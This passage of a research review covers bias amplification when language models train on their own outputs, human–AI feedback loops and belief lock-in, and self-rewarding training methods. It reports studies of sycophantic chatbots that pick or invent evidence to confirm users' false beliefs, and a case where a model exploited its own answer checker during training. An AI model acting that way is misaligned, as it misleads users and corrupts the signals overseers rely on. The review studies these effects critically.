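The researchers also looked for separate causes inside the models. Of 9,216 neurons, they found 3,243 whose weights changed along with political lean and 1,033 whose weights changed along with text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, compared with about 364 expected by chance if the groups were unrelated. This overlap is consistent with unrelated causes, but it doesn't show that the two problems involve different parts of the network.

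### Gender bias before a clear loss of quality

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested gender bias in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, had it complete biographies from their opening words, and trained it on the results for five rounds. Then they measured how differently it recognised the professions of men and women.

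The gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, while perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6. Perplexity is a poor check on quality here because the researchers computed it on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 42% to 32%, so the model was getting worse in other ways.

The best evidence that bias can grow without a loss of quality comes from runs in which each round restarted training from an earlier model. After one round, the gap had risen from 13.2 to 17.5, while MMLU accuracy and accuracy at recognising professions were almost unchanged. In later rounds the gap moved between about 14 and 18, so the size of the first jump may be partly noise, but the gap never returned to its starting value.

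### How a learner's prior leanings accumulate

GPT-2 leaned right even after training on a balanced set of articles, so some of the lean must have come from the model itself. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain this kind of drift with iterated learning, a theory cognitive scientists use to study how languages and beliefs change as each generation learns from the last.

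In this theory, every learner starts with the same prior, meaning the probability it gives each possible rule before seeing any data. Each learner sees examples from the previous learner, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and produces examples for the next learner. The original data enters the chain only once, but the prior influences every generation.

Suppose there are two rules, A and B, and the prior gives A 60% and B 40%. Each learner sees two examples, and each example points to the teacher's rule 75% of the time. If a learner always adopts the more probable rule, it adopts the rule both examples point to, or A if they conflict. When the teacher uses A, the learner adopts B only if both examples point to B, which happens 0.25² = 6.25% of the time. When the teacher uses B, the learner adopts A unless both examples point to B, so it adopts A 1 − 0.75² = 43.75% of the time. In the long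 run, 87.5% of learners use A, even if the first teacher used B.

If learners instead pick a rule at random, with probabilities set by their updated beliefs, 60% of them end up using A, which matches the prior. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe a general proof of this from 2007. As with the nurses, choosing the likelier option amplifies a lean, but sampling doesn't. Even with sampling, though, the original data's influence disappears along the chain of learners, and their choices end up reflecting the prior.

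Ren and colleagues prove that belief converges completely on a rule that the prior favours. This is a stronger result than the example shows, because misleading pairs there keep bringing B back and prevent complete convergence. The proof also treats training as Bayesian updating, which only approximates the training of a real language model.

Amplification can be useful because repeated learning can make a model reliably use a good rule that started out only slightly more probable than a bad one. It can also remove an equally good rule that started out slightly less probable. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend ruling out unsuitable answers between generations. In their word-game test, models leaned towards short, common words. A poster by Ren and colleagues reports that changing a model's weights amplified existing leanings more than showing it earlier outputs as examples did.

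Some properties also improve before they get worse. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on generated text for ten generations and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score, which has a maximum of 1, rose to 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, so a short experiment could miss later damage. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that, in a much simpler mathematical model, a chain of learners can settle on well-structured data instead of degrading.

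### When poorly served users leave

The experiments so far keep the mix of questions fixed. In practice, people who get poor answers may stop using a model, which leaves its developer with less data about what they need. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the usual loop. "Performative" here means that using a model changes the data its successor will learn from.

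In the main experiment, a model continued news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Each round used 5,000 examples. To imitate users leaving, the researchers lowered the left-leaning share from 40% to 22% over three generations. (The main text reports 3,000 left-leaning and 2,000 right-leaning articles at the start, but the data table and the 40% figure imply the reverse.) A classifier judged the model's continuations of 1,000 test articles, half from each side. An unbiased model should score about 50%.

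They compared two ways of training each new model. Retraining starts from the original base model, whereas continued fine-tuning starts from the latest model, so earlier changes remain in its weights. In control runs, human-written continuations replaced the generated ones, but the left-leaning share fell in the same way. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B produced right-leaning text.

| Training | Continuations in the data | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
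|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued fine-tuning | Human | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Continued fine-tuning | Generated | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Retraining | Human | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |
| Retraining | Generated | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |

With continued fine-tuning, generated text raised the right-leaning share by 15.5 points, compared with 3.9 points for human text. The changing mix of articles therefore explains only a small part of the rise. With retraining, generated text added only about 4 points more than human text, probably because retraining discards the changes in the previous model's weights. Continued fine-tuning keeps those changes, so the lean can build up in both the weights and the data.

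Continued fine-tuning on generated text increased bias much more than it reduced quality. The model shifted politically by 15 points, while its MMLU accuracy dropped from 58.2% to 56.5% and its score for coherent writing fell from 2.54 to 2.25 out of 3. A developer who checked only general ability would have seen little sign of the political shift.

### How much do the departures matter?

Wang, Cai and colleagues conclude that departing users generally speed up the growth of this kind of bias, especially under continued fine-tuning. But their results for Llama 2 7B suggest that most of the growth would happen even if no users left.

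| Prompts used in each round | Right-leaning at start | After three generations |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, with a constant mix | 58.0% | 70.6% |
| New prompts, with a constant mix | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| New prompts, with a shrinking left-leaning share | 58.0% | 74.0% |

The bottom row shows more bias than the top one, but those runs differ in both departures and the use of new prompts. The fairest comparison is between the two runs with new prompts, where departures made almost no difference. When the left-leaning share started at 20% instead of 40%, departures added about 1.5 points. Chance could explain differences this small.

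In a second task, the researchers tested whether a model prefers factual answers to creative ones, and found faster growth when users left. The raw scores all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the researchers stretched them to fill the whole scale, which makes small changes look large.

Generated data doesn't always increase bias. In a smaller test, the researchers trained a model to prefer the more coherent of two continuations it had written. With departing users and continued fine-tuning, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3%, and the writing became more coherent. Mixing in another model's text was less helpful. When half of the generated data came from Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share of the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B still rose from 61.6% to 71.8% under continued fine-tuning. The two models may lean the same way, in which case the second adds little independent information.

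### Why performance gaps shrank

Wang, Cai and colleagues found the opposite trend in mathematics. They treated school problems as the well-served group and olympiad problems as the poorly served one, and measured the difference in accuracy between them. The difference shrank over five generations of training on generated solutions.

The narrower gap was hardly an improvement, because accuracy fell overall. Suppose a model solves 80% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones, and after several rounds it solves 60% and 20%. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 40 because accuracy on the easy problems had further to fall, but the model does worse on both.

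Similarly, in one set of Proskurina and colleagues' runs, the gender gap rose from 13.2 to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then, MMLU accuracy was below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Because the gap only compares groups, it can be small even when the model performs badly for everyone.

Training a model on its own outputs can strengthen a political lean but shrink a performance gap. The lean grows because the model keeps learning from its own most common choices. The gap can shrink because the generated solutions contain mistakes, and training on them damages skills the model already had.

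### From small experiments to commercial training

The language models in the experiments on political lean and gender bias had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models are likely to have. Size doesn't have a consistent effect even within this range. On the mathematics task, departing users slowed the decline of a model with 1.5 billion parameters but sped up the decline of one with 7 billion. It would be risky to assume that larger models are either safer or more vulnerable.

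The chains were also too short to show whether Llama 3.1's lean would level off, as GPT-2's did, or keep growing. After three generations, it had nearly stopped growing under retraining but was still rising under continued fine-tuning.

Most of the experiments used fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, and many included no new human text. Commercial developers train on far larger mixtures, and keeping some human text or reweighting the samples can slow the loop. Taori and Hashimoto's bound rises with the share of new data that models write, from 1.1 × δ at one-tenth to 10 × δ at nine-tenths. Applying the bound to a commercial model would require both that share and a measurement of δ, and these experiments provide neither.

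The bound also assumes that human writing stays the same and that all of a model's output returns to the data. But people publish the answers they like and discard others. This selection could remove errors, or favour answers that flatter the people choosing.

How users respond is the least certain part. Wang, Cai and colleagues had no access to data from a commercial service, so they chose in advance the rate at which users leave. Real users might leave much faster than the experiment assumed, stay because they have no good alternative, or complain and get the problem fixed. Departures would matter most if the users who left were the main source of examples that could correct the model.

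## The feedback loop between models and their users

Users who get poor answers may leave, but those who stay can affect later models too. If they adopt a model's view and express it in their own writing and ratings, developers collect that view as new human data. This loop requires the model to change what people think and their changed views to influence a later model. Experiments have tested the first step far more thoroughly than the second.

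### How people pick up an AI system's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

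The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on nearly accurate labels with the same three-point bias toward "more sad", its bias stayed at three points. When they trained it on labels that were random except for that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. The example with photographs of nurses and doctors works the same way.

A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network. For each set of faces, they gave a first answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the sessions, their first answers averaged 56.3% "more sad" and reached 61.4% in the last block, so they had learned the network's bias and were applying it to new faces.

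The researchers also varied who produced the partner's answers and who the participants thought had produced them.

| Actual partner | Partner according to the researchers | "More sad" answers in the last block | Changed answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Another person | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Another person | AI | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Another person | Another person | 51.5% (average of all blocks) | 11.3% |

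Bias did not increase significantly when people had a human partner who was labelled as human. The AI label had a large effect on whether people yielded to their partner's answers, even when those answers came from a person.

AI can also improve people's judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of a set of dots was moving right. A program that overestimated by 25 points on average raised people's estimates by about 2 points, and by 5 points in a longer follow-up. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two programs had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

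The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38.2% of trials, up from 32.4% beforehand. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. The researchers did not test how long any of these effects last.

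*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes a similar result in hiring. People working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that such decisions flow back into training data, so that bias grows with each generation of models. This is plausible, but they infer the loop from separate studies. Glickman and Sharot didn't test the full loop either, since they never retrained their network on the answers of the people it had influenced.

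### How a shared belief can lock in

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model the full feedback loop mathematically in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, each of them makes a new measurement with some random error. A user's private belief is the average of that user's measurements so far. Its precision (one divided by its variance) grows by the same amount each round.

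Users also tell the AI their overall belief, and the AI combines these beliefs and announces the result. Everyone gives more weight to beliefs with higher precision, but discounts other people's claims. The AI multiplies each user's claimed precision by a trust weight λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's by λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the claim at face value, and a weight of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as precise. This gives two rules:

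user's new precision = private precision + λ₂ × AI's previous precision

AI's new precision = private precision + (N − 1) × λ₁ × each user's previous precision

Putting the second rule into the first shows what happens when a belief travels from the users to the AI and back, which takes two rounds:

user's precision = private evidence + (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × user's precision two rounds earlier

The last term is the double counting. The users have already taken that evidence into account, but they count it again because they assume the AI found it independently. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is less than 1, the echo fades with each trip. If it is greater than 1, the echo grows. The threshold is therefore

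(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

With 100 users and one AI (N = 101) and all trust weights at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly on the threshold. If the weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21, so confidence grows by 21% with each round trip, and after 20 trips a piece of evidence has about 45 times its original weight. New measurements arrive at a constant rate, so they matter less and less as confidence grows, and the early errors determine where the shared belief settles.

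Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's belief approaches the truth below the threshold and misses it above. On the threshold it still approaches the truth, but the group becomes overconfident. (The printed theorem refers to the private averages, which always approach the truth. The proof is about the combined beliefs.)

### How wrong is a locked-in belief?

In this theorem, a belief counts as false if it differs from the true value by any amount, however small. With trust weights of 0.11, the equations imply that the final belief typically has about 3% of the error of a single measurement, making it as accurate as an average of about 1,270 measurements.

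That would be good enough for many purposes, but the group keeps getting more confident without getting more accurate, so it would soon ignore a much better measurement. In the model, everyone's errors are independent, which makes the early consensus unusually good. The error would be larger if the users' early mistakes had a common cause, such as a misleading article they had all read.

### A simulation with 100 agents

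Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation to test whether the loop also works with opinions expressed in words. They used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an authority they consulted. The authority could see the group's opinions. In each round, the simulated people asked for the authority's view and updated their own. The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, and another model rated every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

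The agents' opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Opinions on it were divided at first, with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

The prompts probably contributed to this. They described the authority as an expert and included instructions for agents to give an unambiguous stance in under ten words and not to call the issue complex. The agents and the authority were also copies of one model, so that model's leanings could have pulled them all the same way, as a shared prior does in iterated learning. The agents received no new evidence, so the simulation shows that they converged but not that they would resist correction, which lock-in requires.

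### Diversity in real conversations

The same researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a website offering access to ChatGPT. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

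D = 1 − log(average of |T| / |T_uv|) / log |T|

Here |T| is the size of the whole tree and |T_uv| is the size of the branch containing concepts u and v. D is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, an average ratio of 1,000 gives a D of 0.5.

The researchers concentrated on value-laden concepts, meaning those related to morality, politics or religion. The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, although the diversity of all concepts together fell for both models. This is mixed evidence for a general loss of diversity.

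They then checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a new model version. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sharp bend on that date suggests the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downward at all three version changes they could study. For the last GPT-3.5 update, though, only two of six measures showed a significant fall.

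The final analysis tracked the most active 1% of users and controlled for each user's identity, language, time and other factors. All six measures suggested that version changes reduced diversity, but only two results were significant (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030), and the main measure's was not one of them (p = 0.07). The two significant measures rely on the same division of concepts into topics, so they provide little independent confirmation.

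A new version can also differ from the old one in ability, style and what it refuses to do, any of which could change what people ask. Even if the new versions did reduce diversity, that would show only that models influence users, not that training on users' earlier messages was responsible. The measure also tracks subjects rather than opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may mention many of the same concepts, and a group could talk about more subjects while agreeing more about each.

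### Would real users break the loop?

Like real people, the users in the model have other sources of information, since they make a new measurement every round. This evidence still loses its influence because the recirculated confidence grows faster. The model omits evidence that settles a question regardless of how confident people are, such as a bridge collapsing.

Checking an AI's answers catches errors only if users check the answers that are incorrect. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to appear reliable. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making some answers agree with what users already believe. Users are then least likely to catch errors that match their beliefs. Asking a second model may not help much, since different models often give similar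 answers.

A more serious doubt is whether trust stays the same as a group grows. If it does, even trust weights just above 0.001 are enough for lock-in with a million users. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, and that a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' precision, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂ however many users there were. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues did not measure either trust weight for a real system, so their result doesn't show whether ChatGPT and its users are above the threshold.

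Users may also realise that the AI is repeating what they told it, but this helps little in a large group. If each of the 100 users subtracted only their own contribution from the AI's answer, the product would fall from 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ to 99 × λ₁ × λ₂. The other 99 users' contributions would still contain the AI's earlier answers. The loop would end if users reported only what they had observed themselves, but people rarely keep track of where each of their beliefs came from.

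Not all users who notice a model agreeing with them object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. In about 1.3% of these discussions, users reported that it had damaged their trust in the answers, while other users valued the validation as a form of support.

### One user and one chatbot

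With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to be greater than 1, which means at least one side must trust the other more than itself. A sycophantic chatbot comes close to this by supporting whatever the user believes.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model such a conversation. The user starts out 50% sure of a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the claim is true. In each round:

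1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random according to their current belief.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. Usually it picks at random, but with probability π it says whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user updates, believing that the chatbot is impartial.

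Each report multiplies the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 toward one answer or the other, so a surplus of twelve reports for the false answer makes the user 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds. It almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the users became convinced of the false answer. A chatbot that made up random claims did less damage, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinion.

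Stopping the chatbot from lying reduced these spirals but did not end them. When the user states the false view, an impartial chatbot's report supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that must choose between two true facts can support the false view whenever at least one of them supports it, which is 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. A user who thinks the choice was random will drift towards the false view.

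The researchers then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how much. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5, the rate of spirals fell because such frequent agreement is easy to notice. These users found it harder to detect sycophancy when the chatbot selected facts than when it invented them.

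A user with a correct model of the chatbot will rarely become very confident in a false answer. If they start at even odds, their odds on the false answer will average 1 however long the conversation goes on. They can therefore reach 99 to 1 in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy they considered possible, compared with a 50% rate for trusting users of a fully sycophantic chatbot. So the main danger in this model is misplaced trust, and the "ideal Bayesians" of the title are at high risk only when they are wrong about the chatbot. Still, with a billion users, even a small increase in the rate would affect many people.

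Real people may not discount flattery as well as the informed users in the model. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He continued to spiral even after he suspected the chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear.

### Certainty without discovery

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies a chatbot that gives examples fitting the user's hypothesis. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users treat these examples as impartial evidence, the average belief across users doesn't change, but each user becomes more certain. If every user starts out thinking A is 60% likely and B is 40% likely, about 60% of them end up convinced of A and the rest of B. Much the same thing happens in the chains of models that train on one another's samples.

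In one experiment, 557 people tried a version of a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. They then saw two more sequences from GPT-5.1, and each time they guessed the rule and rated their confidence out of 100.

| Sequences the chatbot gave | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
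| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

All the sequences the researchers specified followed the true rule, so even accurate examples can mislead people if they always fit the current guess. Without special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth group, whose chatbot praised them enthusiastically, found the rule 11.8% of the time, so flattery was not the main obstacle.

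Confidence rose only slightly with the ordinary chatbot. The larger difference was that people who saw random sequences learned their first guess was wrong. The task was also short, abstract and unimportant to the participants, who had no strong beliefs to defend.

### Chat logs from people with delusions

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model marked each message that endorsed a delusion, and a statistical model estimated how earlier messages affected the odds that later ones would endorse one.

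| Influence | Average increase in the odds | Turns until half the effect of a message is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | about 3 times | 2.5 |
| User on themselves | about 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on user | about 1.5 times | 0.8 |
| User on chatbot | about 1.3 times | 0.5 |

A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fit the data much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. Users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded quickly. The largest overall effect was the chatbot's influence on its own later messages. This fits the evidence that language models tend to stick with answers they have already given, and suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion may keep endorsing it simply because its earlier messages did.

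These results don't establish cause, because a conversation that stays on one subject for an hour could produce a similar pattern without either side persuading the other. Establishing cause would require an experiment in which researchers deliberately encourage delusions, which would be unethical. The participants also aren't typical users, since they donated their logs to a study of harm and many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

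Such a spiral need not be permanent. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user's belief has two stable states, one accurate and one delusional. In this model, genuine outside evidence can move the user from the delusional state back to the accurate one if it is strong enough.

### Randomised experiments with ordinary users

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general spiral. In its experiment, 1,500 people each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, some with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and others with nobody. The last group made it possible to compare using a chatbot with using no AI, which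 the earlier experiments on sycophantic advice did not do.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but didn't significantly widen it compared with no chatbot.

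Conlon and Schwardmann think users allow for the chatbot's bias and learn from the information that remains. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more, which would make sense if they had learned to discount its flattery.

The convergence between people with opposite leanings is reassuring about individual users becoming more extreme, but less reassuring about lock-in across a population, because a shared AI that drew everyone towards the same belief would also produce it. On factual questions, the gain in accuracy suggests that the convergence was mostly healthy. Accuracy can't provide that check on questions of taste or values, where participants also became more confident in their choices.

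Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed their personal lives every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one, and no less intellectually humble. Their certainty also did not build up over the three weeks. However, the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so the study could not test for a feedback loop that depends on one long conversation history.

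People did change where they wanted to go for advice. Their preference for asking friends and family rather than the AI was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with other people. If these effects continued for years, people could come to rely less on friends and family, one of the independent sources that prevent a feedback loop, but three weeks is too short to tell.

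The two experiments gave different results on whether users want more agreement. In a separate test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the neutral and challenging ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary chatbot, which was already fairly agreeable. People may like that much agreement but no more. They may also want more agreement when they talk about their own lives than when they decide how to invest.

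## Changing what training rewards

A training reward can correct a model's mistakes only if it contains information that didn't come from the model. Graders range from proof checkers, which are almost entirely independent of the model, to older copies of the model, which are barely independent. Most methods for stopping a model from reinforcing its own confidence and biases use graders between these extremes. Others keep the usual reward but also penalize overconfidence or agreeing with a user's mistakes.

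### Rewards from outside the model

External rewards rely on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding a formula for an integral can be hard, but a computer can test a proposed formula by evaluating it at a few points. A proof may take mathematicians years to find, but the proof checker Lean can verify it in seconds. Software can check a program by running it against a set of tests.

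None of these checks depends on how often the model gives an answer. In the earlier example, a wrong answer has a probability of 40% and the right one has 35%. With β = 1, one ideal update on a majority-vote reward raises the wrong answer to 64%, while the same update with an exact checker raises the right answer to 59%. The model still has to give the right answer occasionally, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.

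Ordinary text can also supply an external reward. Some methods reward a model for correctly predicting the next part of a document, and one rewards reasoning according to how much it improves the prediction. Text is abundant, but this reward measures agreement with what people wrote, so if the documents lean towards one political view, the reward probably will too. Code tests have a different weakness, since a program can pass an incomplete set of tests and still be wrong.

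### Models that check their own answers

A model can sometimes do the checking itself. He et al. tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 38 from 4, 6 and 7 may take several attempts, but it is easy to check that 6 × 7 − 4 is 38.

The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. The model attempted each puzzle, then a second prompt asked it whether its solution was correct, and its verdict became the reward. Both models ended up more accurate than when they were rewarded for certainty, measured by token probabilities. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the model exploiting its own checker. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept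 rising.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the model produces the verdict, so it is only as independent as the model's arithmetic. Even a mediocre checker can help if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, one ideal update with β = 1 in the 40–35 example raises the right answer to 52% and lowers the leading wrong answer to 30%. But if the model repeats its mistake when checking and accepts that wrong answer 95% of the time, the wrong answer rises to 47% and stays ahead.

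The wording of the checking prompt also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of the two prompts the researchers tried. The post-trained version improved with both, from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. A developer without correct answers to compare against might not notice that a prompt was failing.

The test puzzles were new but of the same kind as the training puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement carries over to other tasks. Many answers are also hard to check. Without a reference source, a model can't verify the year someone received an honour unless it has already learned the correct year, and a program can't check whether someone was right to skip a friend's wedding.

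### Pooling answers from several models

When developers have no checker, they can use other models instead. Tan and colleagues' version, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), trains two or more models side by side and rewards their answers using all the models' votes.

Pooling answers from different models can correct one model's mistake. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, while a second gives the same answers 20% and 45% of the time. Used alone, the first model would reinforce its wrong answer. When the two are pooled, the averages are 30% for the wrong answer and 40% for the right one, so the right answer wins the vote.

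RLER then mixes a hard reward, which is 1 for the pooled majority answer and 0 for any other, with a soft reward equal to the answer's share of the pooled samples:

reward = α × hard reward + (1 − α) × soft reward

Here α is the pool's confidence in its majority answer, which depends on both the votes and the token probabilities. (In their earlier preprint, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, printed the two weights the other way round.)

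Suppose α equals the majority answer's share. If the pool splits 40–35 in favour of a wrong answer, the wrong answer earns 0.64 and the right one 0.21. The gap is 0.43 instead of 1, so the error grows more slowly. If the wrong answer has 90% of the votes, it earns 0.99 and the right answer at most 0.01, so the mix offers almost no protection against a confident mistake.

Finally, RLER limits how many samples of each answer it uses for training. The lower the pool's confidence in its majority answer, the fewer samples of that answer RLER keeps. Suppose two models produce 16 samples, of which six give the same wrong answer, five are right and five give various other wrong answers. If confidence is measured by vote share, the limit for the majority answer is 8 × 6/16 = 3. RLER then drops three of the six samples of that answer and keeps all five right ones.

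After training, the researchers merge the models' weights into a single model, so using it costs no more than using one of the originals.

### How much RLER improves accuracy

The preprint reports that RLER gains 13.6% over the best intrinsic reward, but the version published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, reports 6.2%. RLER's score is the same in both, and the gain is smaller because the later version adds stronger methods to the comparison. The best of these is Co-rewarding, which takes its votes from answers to a reworded question or from an older version of the model.

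The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the researchers trained on the DAPO problems and tested on six other sets of mathematics problems.

| Training reward | Average accuracy | At least one right answer in 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Right answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

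The headline percentages are relative differences. RLER's 37.5% is 13.6% higher than 33.0% and 6.2% higher than Co-rewarding's 35.3%, a lead over Co-rewarding of 2.2 percentage points. Its 3.6% shortfall against training on correct answers is 1.4 points. RLER lost some of the model's rarer correct answers, but fewer than the other intrinsic rewards did.

The shortfall was much larger on the generated arithmetic problems. A four-model version of RLER reached 71.5% accuracy there, compared with 60.4% for the best other intrinsic reward and 93.2% for training on right answers. Training on right answers had raised accuracy by 13 points on the mathematics tests and 52 points on arithmetic. RLER achieved about 89% of that gain on the mathematics tests but only 58% on arithmetic.

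RLER also worked outside mathematics, but its advantage was smaller. After training on general questions from the web, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 55.1% on MMLU-Pro with RLER, 54.8% with Co-rewarding and 56.4% when training used the correct answers.

Most of the benefit comes from pooling votes. On arithmetic, replacing one model's majority vote with a pooled vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%. Mixing hard and soft rewards added 2.0 points, and selecting samples added another 1.9.

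### When pooled models share an error

RLER's models start as identical copies, so they begin with the same misconceptions. They become different by training on different questions. In the main experiment, their pooled vote was more accurate than the average model by 0.5 points at the start of training, 4.9 points when it was 40% complete, and 2.1 points at the end. The models' errors apparently became less alike for a while.

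Selecting samples only partly compensates for a wrong majority. When the pooled majority was wrong, the reward error was 65.5% using every sample and 50.5% using RLER's selection. Excluding the majority answer would have cut the error to 8.7%. But when the majority was right, that rule would have kept only about four samples in 16, none of them correct. The method can't distinguish the two cases without other evidence about the answer.

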